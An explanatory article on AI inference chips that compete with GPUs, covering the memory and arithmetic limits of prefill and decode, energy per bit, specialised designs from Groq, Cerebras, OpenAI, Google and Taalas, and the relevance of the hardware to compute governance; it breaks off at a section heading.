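# AI inference chips that compete with GPUs: their energy-efficiency claims and what they mean for compute governance

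## What is AI inference, and why do GPUs do most of it?

Inference means running a trained artificial-intelligence model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a few lines of code. During training, a developer passes large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine what it produces. After training ends for a given version of a model, inference continues for as long as people use that version.

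Graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from the American company Nvidia, do most AI training and inference. They were originally designed to draw images in computer games. A growing number of companies now sell inference chips, designed mainly or only to run trained models, and advertise them as using less electricity than GPUs for the same work. Judging that claim, or seeing why it might matter to a government that regulates AI through its hardware, requires knowing what takes up a chip's time and energy while it serves a request.

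### One request, step by step

When someone pastes a long report into a chatbot and asks for a summary, software splits the text into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and generates. A token is often a short word or part of one. To produce the summary, the model repeatedly computes how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far.

In prefill, the chip processes all the input tokens together, in one pass through the model's parameters. For each token it computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, and stores them in the key-value cache. The model uses these numbers to take account of earlier text when it processes later tokens. Without the cache, the chip would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token.

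In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. Each pass runs the newest token through the parameters, adds its keys and values to the cache, reads the entire cache, and picks the next token. The passes cannot run in parallel, because each one needs the token produced by the one before. So reading a report of 8,000 tokens may take a single pass in prefill, while writing a summary of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes in decode.

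### Why arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode

On each pass the chip fetches numbers from memory, then multiplies and adds them. Whichever takes longer sets the pace.

SRAM is memory inside the processor. It is very fast, but it takes up so much costly silicon that a GPU has room for only a little. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, beside the processor. It is slower than SRAM but holds far more. A large model's parameters do not fit in a GPU's SRAM, so the GPU has to read them from HBM on every pass. HBM's bandwidth is the number of bytes it can deliver per second.

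*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives figures for both phases. Its example is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with one trillion parameters that anyone can download, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. At four bits each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes. The rack's HBM can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

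In prefill, that one read serves every input token of every user. The arithmetic takes about a millisecond per user for an input of 8,000 tokens. With 100 users at once, the rack calculates for roughly 100 milliseconds and fetches for one, so faster memory would hardly help.

During decode, the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes again for each token of the answer. Over 1,000 tokens, that takes 868 milliseconds, plus about half a millisecond per user to read the cache. For the same 100 users, fetching data now takes about 920 milliseconds and arithmetic about 50, so the arithmetic circuits are idle about 95 per cent of the time.

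The same imbalance appears in energy use. Engineers measure energy in joules and power in watts. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 700 watts for ten seconds uses 7,000 joules. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, estimate the energy of a request by adding the energy used for arithmetic to the energy used for memory traffic. For the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, they use 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules for every bit that crosses from HBM. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, which together take about one picojoule, while fetching the parameter's 16 bits takes about 187.

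Taken alone, that ratio exaggerates the problem, because a parameter loaded from memory can serve many users before the chip discards it. At 180 users, the two energy figures would be about equal. The cache doesn't get this saving, because each user's cached data is useless to other users. The estimates also cover only the GPU, not cooling, networking or the rest of the server, and their coefficients come from small benchmark programs rather than a working chatbot service.

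### Batches

Operators keep GPUs busy in decode mainly by sharing each fetch among users. The requests a chip serves at the same time are called a batch. Operators also use the idle arithmetic circuits for the prefill work of the next batch. With both measures in place, and assuming the hardware performs exactly to specification, Epoch AI's formulas give the following speeds for the rack.

| Users served at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
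|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

Up to about 870 users, a larger batch produces many more tokens from the same machine and slows each user only a little. Past that point, arithmetic becomes the limit in decode too, so total output stops rising and each user waits longer. The speed at which one user receives output is called interactivity, and the operator has to trade it against the cost of each token.

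The crossover depends heavily on the workload. With inputs of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000, it falls to about 130 users, because the arithmetic of attending to earlier text grows faster than the memory traffic. Software also changes it. Many operators probably use a small "draft" model that guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses in a single pass. Each correct guess saves a full read of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that this technique can triple decode output at a given batch size.

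Real GPUs fall well short of the figures in the table. When Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of a closely related Kimi model, the GPUs reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also includes the time GPUs spend passing data to one another, so the memory itself probably performs better than 30 per cent implies. Still, the timings and the bandwidth figure both suggest that memory traffic limits decode speed.

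### How GPUs became the default

GPUs do most of the world's inference mainly because of training and software, even though much of their arithmetic capacity goes unused during decode.

A GPU has many small processing cores that carry out the same instruction on many pieces of data at once. Games need this to colour millions of pixels, and neural networks need it because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia took the important step in 2006, when it replaced the separate circuits for different graphics tasks with uniform cores that could do a wider range of work. In 2007 it released CUDA, a platform for writing programs of any kind for its GPUs.

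This flexibility suited training because AI researchers kept trying new types of network, which needed new code but not a new chip. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with a network trained on two Nvidia gaming GPUs using CUDA, and many other researchers followed them onto the same hardware. Nvidia then added fast 16-bit arithmetic and HBM to its data-centre GPUs in 2016, and in 2017 it introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single operation. It also wrote libraries of ready-made AI routines for CUDA, and the programming tools that researchers adopted, such as PyTorch, generally worked first and best on Nvidia's chips.

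Companies then used the same hardware for inference. A company that has trained a model on Nvidia GPUs can serve it on the same machines with the same code. Moving to another chip means adapting the software, tuning it again and checking that the outputs still match, none of which improves the model. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe GPUs as the de facto standard for both training and inference, and find that AMD's and Intel's best GPUs have narrowed the performance gap with Nvidia's without much reducing its dominance. That is roughly what one would expect if software and habit matter a good deal alongside speed, but the study excludes CUDA and so doesn't measure how much they matter.

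Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double. Over a decade, those rates would multiply arithmetic speed about 130-fold and bandwidth about eightfold. Prefill benefits from nearly all of that arithmetic speed, while decode benefits from rather little of it.

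Nvidia's rivals target this gap. Sha Rabii, president of the chip start-up Majestic Labs, said in The Daily Upside's *In AI Chip Race, Nvidia's Biggest Customers Become Competitors* that a GPU's computing power sits idle while "waiting for data to come from memory". Rabii has a commercial interest in this claim, since his company sells a server whose main selling point is a very large memory. Epoch AI's timings support the claim for decode with small batches but contradict it for prefill.

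Many of the competing products are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one kind of job. Data-centre GPUs have circuits for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, and some also have graphics hardware. An AI ASIC can leave these out and use the space and power for multiplication or memory. This makes it less adaptable. Designing a chip takes years, and if AI models change in the meantime, a GPU will usually handle the new ones better.

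The categories of GPU and ASIC overlap, since Nvidia's Tensor Cores are specialised AI circuits inside a general-purpose chip, and most AI ASICs are programmable to some degree. Some ASICs are used for training as well as inference. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) have long handled both, whereas Microsoft aimed its Maia 200, launched in January 2026, at inference. Any chip that speeds up AI arithmetic, including a GPU, is called an accelerator.

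### How much of AI computing is inference?

Nobody has a reliable figure for inference's share of AI computing worldwide, and the best evidence concerns single companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and training combined. In 2024 research and training had taken the larger share. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Epoch AI relies on press reports of the company's finances, which give $4.1 billion for training models in 2025 and imply $2.7 billion for inference. Inference would then be about 40 per cent of the company's spending on computing.

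These shares do not apply to everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest goes to uses such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, whose split between training and inference is unknown. Published claims about inference's overall share conflict. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of AI's energy use to inference, based on data from the largest cloud companies. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and power grids from the same month, says inference accounts for a minority. The company figures of 40 to 50 per cent fall between these claims, but they measure computing capacity and spending, which may not match electricity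 use exactly.

The direction is much less disputed. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference grows with the number of users and the number of tokens each task consumes. The second factor has become important with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* gives the example of one user request that sets off 50 such calls. Epoch AI found that rough indicators of token demand were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Token counts don't reflect the size of the models used, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Capacity has kept growing since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agents' inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

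Operators also have a financial incentive to save energy. *From Barrier to Bridge* points out that training uses up capital while inference brings in revenue. A data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, so an operator that uses fewer joules per token can produce more tokens to sell. This is why the makers of inference chips talk so much about energy.

Governments can track, allocate or restrict AI development through the chips and data centres it needs, an approach called compute governance. It rests on the premise that advanced chips are few, countable and made by a handful of firms, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm without leaving much trace. Data from Epoch AI broadly support this premise. It estimates that worldwide sales up to the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, measured by peak arithmetic speed. Its count of who owns the chips covers just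 five makers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though Epoch AI cautions that its data do not capture every chip.

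## Why can a specialised chip use less energy per token?

Most chips that compete with GPUs save energy by moving data less, because fetching the parameters takes far more energy than the arithmetic when batches are small. A designer can move data over shorter distances, send fewer bits, use each fetched parameter for more users, or switch off idle circuits. GPUs do all of this to some degree. An inference chip takes one or two of these measures much further, but usually has less memory or runs a narrower range of models as a result.

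### What it costs to move a bit

Sending a bit along a wire means charging or discharging the wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. *RPU*, a Harvard design study for a decode chip (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026), estimates that moving a bit inside a memory chip takes 0.2 picojoules per millimetre. Moving a 16-bit number one millimetre would then take 3.2 picojoules, about six times the 0.52 picojoules that an H100 needs for one 16-bit operation.

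A parameter stored in HBM travels much further than a millimetre. The memory opens a row of cells, sends the bits across a DRAM layer and down through the stack, and drives them over a short link to the processor. According to earlier research cited by Adiletta and colleagues, 74 per cent of the memory's energy goes to moving bits within the stack, 14 per cent to the link and 12 per cent to opening the row. The bits must then cross the processor to reach the right multiplier.

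Estimates of the total differ by a factor of more than three. Adiletta and colleagues use 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory. *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Samsung, uses 5.74. Vartziotis and colleagues gave 11.68 for the H100. Their figure is probably higher because benchmarks on a working GPU also include the energy used to move data across the processor. The calculations below use the middle estimate, 5.74.

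SRAM needs less energy than DRAM because its wires are shorter, but the saving shrinks as the memory grows. Lee and colleagues put a 128-megabyte SRAM block at 0.92 picojoules per bit and a one-gigabyte block at 2.42. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, puts a DRAM access at roughly a hundred times the energy of an on-chip one. Lee and colleagues cite the same ratio as background, but by their own figures DRAM uses about six times as much energy as the smaller block and little more than twice as much as the larger. The hundredfold gap may hold for tiny memories right beside a multiplier, but a language model would need a great many of those.

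A designer can also build the parameters into the circuitry, so that the chip never reads them from memory. Li (2025) models such a chip in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* and finds that multiplying an input by a parameter still takes about 4 picojoules, nearly all of it used in the wires that carry the input to the right place.

| Where the parameter sits | Picojoules per bit read | Picojoules per 8-bit parameter | Estimate from |
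|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, higher figure | 5.74 | 46 | Lee and colleagues |
| HBM3E, lower figure | 3.44 | 28 | Adiletta and colleagues |
| SRAM, one-gigabyte block | 2.42 | 19 | Lee and colleagues |
| SRAM, 128-megabyte block | 0.92 | 7 | Lee and colleagues |
| Fixed in the circuitry | no read | about 4, for wiring | Li |

The last row is the least certain because Li modelled the chip on an older manufacturing process and did not build it. The row also includes wiring across the chip, which the memory rows mostly leave out.

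### Sharing the cost among users

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits of parameters, and every decode step reads all of them. At 5.74 picojoules per bit, each step uses 3.2 joules for these reads. That is 3.2 joules per token for a single user, or 0.05 joules per token if 64 users share the step.

Batching does not reduce the energy used for arithmetic per token, because each user's token needs its own multiplications. At 0.52 picojoules per operation and two operations per parameter, the arithmetic takes about 0.07 joules per token. The table combines this with the energy for reading memory and includes the smaller SRAM block for comparison. Its last column gives the fastest speed that an ideal H100 could offer each user from HBM.

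| Users sharing each step | Reading from HBM, joules per token | Reading from SRAM, joules per token | Arithmetic, joules per token | Top speed per user on one H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 48 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.07 | 48 |
| 64 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 48 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 14 |

An H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the 70 gigabytes of parameters takes about 21 milliseconds. That limits each user to 48 tokens per second, even when there are few users. The arithmetic takes roughly 0.14 milliseconds per user and can overlap with the reading, so the arithmetic for up to about 150 users fits within the 21 milliseconds. With 512 users the arithmetic takes 72 milliseconds, and every user has to wait for it. Going from 64 users to 512 cuts the energy per token by about a third and each user's speed by more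 than two thirds.

In practice the slowdown starts much sooner because of the key-value caches. According to Li's figures, Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model from Meta, stores 16 kilobytes in each of its 32 layers for every token of the conversation. A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore fills about 2 gigabytes, and reading that from HBM takes nearly 0.1 joules for every new token, whatever the batch size. Newer models shrink the cache by letting several parallel attention calculations share the same keys and values (eight share one set in GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI), but long conversations make it larger again.

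Operators who want fast replies have one more reason to keep batches small. Adiletta and colleagues argue that guessing tokens ahead with a draft model only works well at small batch sizes. When they ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100s for 32 users, the GPUs drew 90 per cent of their rated power in prefill. In decode, the GPUs drew 34 per cent and used only 32 per cent of their memory bandwidth. In separate tests of single calculations, an H100 used about one picojoule per operation with a full load of arithmetic, and between ten and a thousand times as much at small batch sizes.

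A chip's energy advantage over a GPU depends on the batch sizes at which the two are compared. A design that uses almost no energy for memory reads saves a lot of energy per token when it serves one user who wants fast responses, but fairly little when it serves many users at once.

### Keeping the whole model in SRAM

Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia has since acquired, designed its Language Processing Unit (LPU) to hold a model's parameters in SRAM on the processor. Each current-generation LPU has only 500 megabytes of SRAM, so operators have to spread a model across many LPUs. The Groq 3 LPX rack links 256 of them, which together have 128 gigabytes of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of 40 petabytes per second (NVIDIA, 2026). This is about 70 times the HBM bandwidth of the 72-GPU rack in Epoch AI's example. In principle, the LPX could read the 70-billion-parameter model in under two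 microseconds.

The chips also leave out much of the hardware that a GPU uses to schedule data fetches as it runs. Groq's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, plans every calculation and data transfer in advance. Nvidia mainly advertises this advance planning for its predictable timing, since a user's tokens arrive at a steady pace even when the machine is busy.

Based on the table, SRAM cuts the combined energy for reading and arithmetic from about 3.3 joules per token to 0.6 when there is one user. The saving falls to about a third at 64 users and about 7 per cent at 512.

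The drawback is that each chip has very little memory. The parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140 LPUs, more than half the rack, and users' caches would need additional space. Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model from the previous section, would need four racks for its parameters alone. All those chips draw some power even while they wait for one another. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) calls SRAM-only designs insufficient and points out that both Groq and its rival Cerebras later had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson both work at Google, whose own chips use HBM, but the calculations above support the same conclusion.

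Cerebras reduces the need to send data between chips, which requires moving it off the silicon and across a circuit board or cable. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across, and then cut them apart. Cerebras instead keeps the largest possible square of the wafer whole and uses it as one processor. The current version, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to *GPU帝国松动* (2026), a survey of inference chips on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

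Dividing the memory by the number of cores gives about 49 kilobytes per core. Wires that span 49 kilobytes are far shorter than those in a 128-megabyte block, so the energy per bit should fall well below 0.92 picojoules, and the hundredfold figure starts to look plausible. However, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading parameters still dominates the power use of SRAM chips, since an SRAM access typically uses several times as much energy as the calculation it feeds. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) gives a figure of about ten times.

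Capacity is again the weak point. Adiletta and colleagues note that the example model needs four wafers at 16 bits per parameter. At 8 bits it needs two. Customers also can't buy half a wafer, so the design is awkward for anyone with modest traffic.

Adiletta and colleagues propose a memory between SRAM and HBM. An ordinary HBM stack holds 48 gigabytes and needs long internal wires to reach them all. A fast decode machine needs many stacks for their bandwidth but leaves most of their capacity unused. The proposed stack holds 768 megabytes and would need 1.45 picojoules per bit instead of 3.44. Each gigabyte would cost 1.8 times as much, but an operator would buy far fewer gigabytes. These figures come from simulation, and no one has manufactured the stack.

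### Shorter trips from HBM

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, keeps HBM and rearranges the processor around it. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures it. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an industry conference, lists 216 gibibytes of HBM4, the newest generation, with a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, and a rated package power of 700 watts.

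An H100 presents its memory to software as one large pool and scatters data across all of it so that every core can reach every address. Programmers rarely have to think about where data is stored, but Adiletta and colleagues point out that this design increases the average distance data travels, since a core often needs data from the far side of a large die. Jalapeño instead gives each group of cores its own nearby slice of HBM, and software has to place the parameters and cache entries each group needs in its slice. Data that must cross the chip travels on a separate network.

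The design of the multipliers also saves energy. According to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a commentary by the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, OpenAI's patents describe a grid of multipliers that loads a block of parameters once and holds it in place while the users' data streams through. The chip therefore moves each parameter only once for all the users in a batch. Google's TPUs belong to the same broad family of designs.

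Jalapeño also switches off blocks that a given phase doesn't need, so idle arithmetic circuits draw less power during decode. It gives an unusually large share of its power to memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack delivering 1,638 gigabytes per second draws roughly 40 watts, or about 3 picojoules per bit. If Jalapeño's memory uses the same energy per bit, it would draw around 375 of the package's 700 watts at full bandwidth. Adiletta and colleagues estimate that GPUs such as the H100 allocate only 30 to 40 per cent of their rated power to memory interfaces.

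OpenAI gave up generality with its chip, which TechInsights describes as suitable only for inference. TechInsights also calls the maturity of the chip's software a weak point. Placing data by hand is laborious, and OpenAI relies on its own AI models to write and tune the low-level code. That may work well for a company that serves a few models in huge volumes, but it would suit a cloud provider with thousands of customers much less.

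Google made a milder version of the same choice with its eighth-generation TPUs, which come as one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another for serving, the TPU 8i. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says that the TPU 8i pairs 288 gigabytes of HBM with 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much SRAM as its predecessor, so that a model's "active working set" stays on the chip. That presumably means intermediate results and the most heavily used parts of the cache, since 384 megabytes can hold only about half a per cent of the parameters in the 70-billion-parameter example.

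Lee and colleagues simulated a large model on hardware resembling eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Raising the on-chip memory from 128 megabytes to 4 gigabytes, using a denser type of memory still under development, cut the energy for prefill by up to 24 per cent. The saving was largest with long inputs and shrank in larger batches, where arithmetic dominated energy use. On those results, increasing SRAM to 384 megabytes is useful but can't account for a large saving by itself.

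The rest of the TPU 8i's design concerns traffic between chips. When many chips share a model, they have to combine their partial results over and over, and on most accelerators the data goes into the main processor for this and often through HBM as well. The TPU 8i does these sums in a separate piece of silicon beside the network connections, which ServeTheHome reports removes both the trip to the main processor and the HBM accesses. Google also changed the network so that a message needs at most 7 hops between chips, against 16 in the doughnut-shaped layout it prefers for training. Google Cloud says the chip suits post-training as well as serving, so Google has not confined it to inference in the way OpenAI has confined Jalapeño. (Post-training is the stage in which a developer refines a model after its first large training run.)

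### Computing in the memory, or next to it

Another way to reduce the distance data travels is to put the multipliers in or near the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish two versions of this idea, which other writers often treat as the same. Processing in memory puts the logic on the same piece of silicon as the memory cells, while processing near memory puts them on separate pieces that sit very close together.

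The American start-up d-Matrix builds multipliers into the cells of a fast on-chip memory in its Corsair accelerator, so parameters hardly move before the chip uses them. This memory is also small. According to Huxiu, a pair of cards has 4 gigabytes and a full rack has 128 gigabytes, the same as Nvidia's LPX rack. The Corsair rack's memory bandwidth is 9.6 petabytes per second. Corsair also has a larger memory outside the processor for less urgent work, but using it brings back the long data transfers that the design is meant to avoid.

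Other designers add processors to ordinary DRAM, which holds far more, but the process that makes good DRAM makes slow, power-hungry logic. The software is also harder to write. Ma and Patterson estimate that programmers would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data, whereas putting the processors on separate chips next to the memory allows pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. They conclude that this second approach, processing near memory, is better for data centres, even though processing in memory offers more bandwidth per watt.

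Placing a processor inside DRAM or at the foot of an HBM stack does not remove the energy that the DRAM itself uses. *Sangam* (2025), a design that puts processors into DRAM modules, still uses most of its energy to open rows and read data, with only about 5 to 20 per cent going to computing and communication. Similarly, movement inside the stack accounts for three quarters of HBM's energy. A processor at the foot of the stack would avoid moving data over the link and across a separate chip, but not within the stack. Ma and Patterson nevertheless expect it to use two to three times less power than a processor beside ordinary HBM. If they are right, moving data on the processor's side must use a lot of energy.

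Stacking also makes cooling harder, since two hot layers must shed heat through one surface. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly, which is still fast enough for decode because decode needs little arithmetic.

### Fixing the parameters in the silicon

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, builds chips that each run a single model. AMD acquired the company in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). Taalas's first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and cannot run any other.

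A foundry prints each layer of a chip through a photomask, a patterned plate that works like a stencil. Taalas writes the model's parameters into that pattern as mask ROM, a type of memory that can't be changed after manufacture. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says that a single transistor stores four bits and performs the multiplication that uses them. The chip has no HBM. It keeps the key-value cache in SRAM, along with small sets of adjustments that let customers fine-tune the model.

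The chip doesn't need large batches to be efficient, because it never fetches parameters and so has no fetching energy to spread across requests. A single user can get the full speed, which Taalas says is more than 17,000 tokens per second. The card draws about 200 watts.

The most obvious drawback of this design is that each new model needs a new chip. Taalas reduces the problem by changing only two metal layers, and says it can go from a finished model to working cards in two months. Liu and colleagues estimate that, without a method like this, wiring GPT-oss 120B directly into silicon would cost more than $6 billion in photomasks, because every chip in the set would carry different parameters and so need different masks. They propose putting the parameters into a few upper layers of wiring so that the chips can share all the other masks. This lowers the estimated cost to $184 million for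 the first version and $44 million for each later update.

The size of the chip also limits how many parameters it can hold. The HC1 holds 8 billion on 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a standard machine can print. To fit the model, Taalas stored its parameters at 3 and 6 bits, and it acknowledges that this made the answers worse. The next generation uses a standard 4-bit format. The Next Platform expects larger models to run across dozens of cards.

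The cache changes with every token, so it can't go into read-only memory. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that fixing the parameters does nothing to reduce cache traffic. Each of Liu and colleagues' simulated chips would draw 308 watts, of which the array with the built-in parameters takes 25 per cent, the on-chip memory for the cache 28 per cent, the interface to HBM 20 per cent, and links to other chips 16 per cent. The array's share is low partly because the model uses only 4 of its 128 blocks of specialised parameters at a time, which leaves most of the array idle. But other parts of the chip clearly still use a lot of power after the parameter fetches are removed.

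Li's figures suggest a further limit on the specialised chip's advantage. Li compared the modelled chip with a GPU that reads every parameter for each token, and assumed that the GPU's memory uses 20 picojoules per bit, three to six times the figures used by Lee or Adiletta and their colleagues. At 5.74 picojoules per bit and a batch of more than about 15 users, the GPU's reading and arithmetic together would use less energy per token than Li's chip, which uses 4 picojoules per multiplication. A modern manufacturing process would lower Li's number, and the GPU's number omits its internal wiring, so the crossover could be well above 15 users. There is still a crossover, though, which comparisons with a GPU serving one user at a time don't show.

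*Exstill* (2026) describes a compromise for small models, a chip that fixes the model's architecture (the sequence and shape of its calculations) but loads the parameters as data. An operator can then install a new release with the same architecture without replacing the chip.

### Cheaper arithmetic

The designs described so far all target the first column of figures in the batch table. Tensordyne, the start-up behind a system called Napier, instead targets the arithmetic.

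Multiplier circuits are larger than adders and use more energy. If a chip stores numbers as logarithms, it can multiply two of them by adding, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Tensordyne uses this principle in its Napier system. However, a neural network adds about as often as it multiplies, and adding two numbers in logarithmic form takes a conversion or a lookup table, either of which uses energy and can introduce small errors. In a headline for the German site Hardwareluxx, Andreas Schilling describes the system as an attack on Nvidia and Google (Schilling, in *Tensordyne Napier*), but whether it can compete with them depends on how efficiently it does those additions.

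In the batch table, arithmetic accounts for 2 per cent of the combined energy for a single user reading from HBM, so even multiplication that used no energy would save almost nothing. The share rises to about 60 per cent at 64 users and over 90 per cent at 512. Prefill resembles the 512-user case because thousands of tokens share each read. Lower-energy arithmetic therefore saves the most with large batches and in prefill, where SRAM saves the least, so the two approaches are complementary.

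Etched, another American start-up, lowers the voltage instead. The energy needed to switch a circuit rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy per operation to about a quarter. Etched claims, according to Huxiu, that its arithmetic units run at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. Circuits switch more slowly at low voltage, so the chip needs more of them to do the same work. Etched makes room for them by supporting only the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, so the chip would have little use if developers moved to another type.

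### One chip for prefill, another for decode

Since prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, an operator can run them on different machines. A chip with high arithmetic throughput processes the user's input and builds the key-value cache. It then sends the cache over a network to a chip with fast memory, which generates the answer. Each machine can stay busy with the work it does well, and prefill and decode don't interrupt each other. Many operators already split the work this way between two groups of identical GPUs.

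The gain could be larger with different hardware. Intel and the chip company SambaNova propose using GPUs for prefill, SambaNova's processors for decode, and ordinary Intel processors to run the tools that AI agents use. Nvidia's LPX splits decode itself between GPUs and LPUs. For each token, a model alternates between attention, which reads the cache, and feed-forward layers, which process the result using only the model's parameters. Li notes that feed-forward layers contain 60 to 67 per cent of a typical model's parameters. These parameters don't change during inference, so they can be stored in the LPUs' SRAM. The caches grow with every conversation and need more room, so Nvidia runs attention on its Rubin GPUs, which have HBM. Data for each token has to pass back and forth between the two kinds of chip, so Nvidia sells them as a single system with fast links and software to coordinate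 them.

OpenAI argued against splitting prefill and decode across separate chips when it presented Jalapeño. The balance between the two phases shifts through the day and between applications, so a company that buys a fixed number of each chip will often have some idle, and an idle accelerator still draws power for its memory, network connections and circuits. Splitting also requires sending the cache between chips, which by Li's figures means moving about 2 gigabytes for a 4,000-token input even with the small Llama 2. OpenAI's alternative is a single chip that keeps the cache in place and switches parts of itself on and off as the phases change.

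Each company is defending its own product. Which approach is better probably depends on the operator's scale and how steady demand is. A very large operator can average out demand across many users and move machines between tasks, so it would lose little to idle chips. Splitting the work between different chips also looks better when customers will pay extra for speed, because a GPU alone can't deliver a thousand tokens per second to one user without shrinking its batches and wasting most of its energy. When the load is mixed and unpredictable, the case for OpenAI's single balanced chip is stronger.

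### What GPUs can copy

Several of these savings are open to GPUs as well, and Nvidia and AMD have been taking them.

The simplest way to save energy is to store parameters in fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the energy needed to read each parameter from any type of memory. *Any-Rate* (2026) estimates energy per token from the number of bits read plus the energy of the arithmetic, which is the usual method in circuit research. For LLaMA 2 7B at 4 bits per parameter, this gives about 0.12 joules per token for a single user, most of it for memory traffic. The paper's technique lets a model run at about 2 to 4 bits, in half-bit steps. Recent GPUs also have circuits for 4-bit formats, and the GPU results that OpenAI compared with Jalapeño included 4-bit runs. Using too few bits makes a model less accurate, as Taalas found with its 3-bit parameters.

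Memory makers also sell to both GPU makers and their competitors. Ma and Patterson list a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second for each HBM stack in the H100's generation and 2,048 for HBM4. Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU, which has eight HBM4 stacks, at up to about 22 terabytes per second, compared with 15.4 for Jalapeño. The energy per bit also seems to be falling. Lee and colleagues use 6.6 picojoules for HBM2E, from 2019, and 5.74 for HBM3E. Ma and Patterson's ballpark for HBM4 implies about 3, though the two sources count energy differently. But HBM bandwidth became about 35 per cent more expensive per unit between 2023 and 2025.

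Fast links within a rack let dozens of GPUs share one model, with enough combined memory for the caches of hundreds of users. That allows large batches at a decent speed. Software can spread the energy of each memory read over still more tokens. In the version of token guessing that OpenAI described, one pass of the large model can yield up to eight tokens, so one user's tokens can share a read as a batch of eight users would, although wrong guesses waste some arithmetic. Rival chips can also use token guessing, so it lowers energy use on both sides. It may still narrow the gap between them, because it cuts the number of reads, and the specialised designs save energy on each read.

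Some savings would be hard for a GPU to match without becoming a different product. Nvidia could shrink the arithmetic circuits to leave more power for memory, but customers who train models on the same chip need that arithmetic capacity. It could make programmers place data by hand, as OpenAI does, but much existing GPU software assumes one shared pool of memory. Adding on-chip memory would be easier. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of two of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, raising the on-chip cache from 40 megabytes to 1 gigabyte with the new stacked memory cut the energy for reading a long input by 44 per cent. The larger cache added less than a quarter to the chip's area.

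## How is the energy used per token measured?

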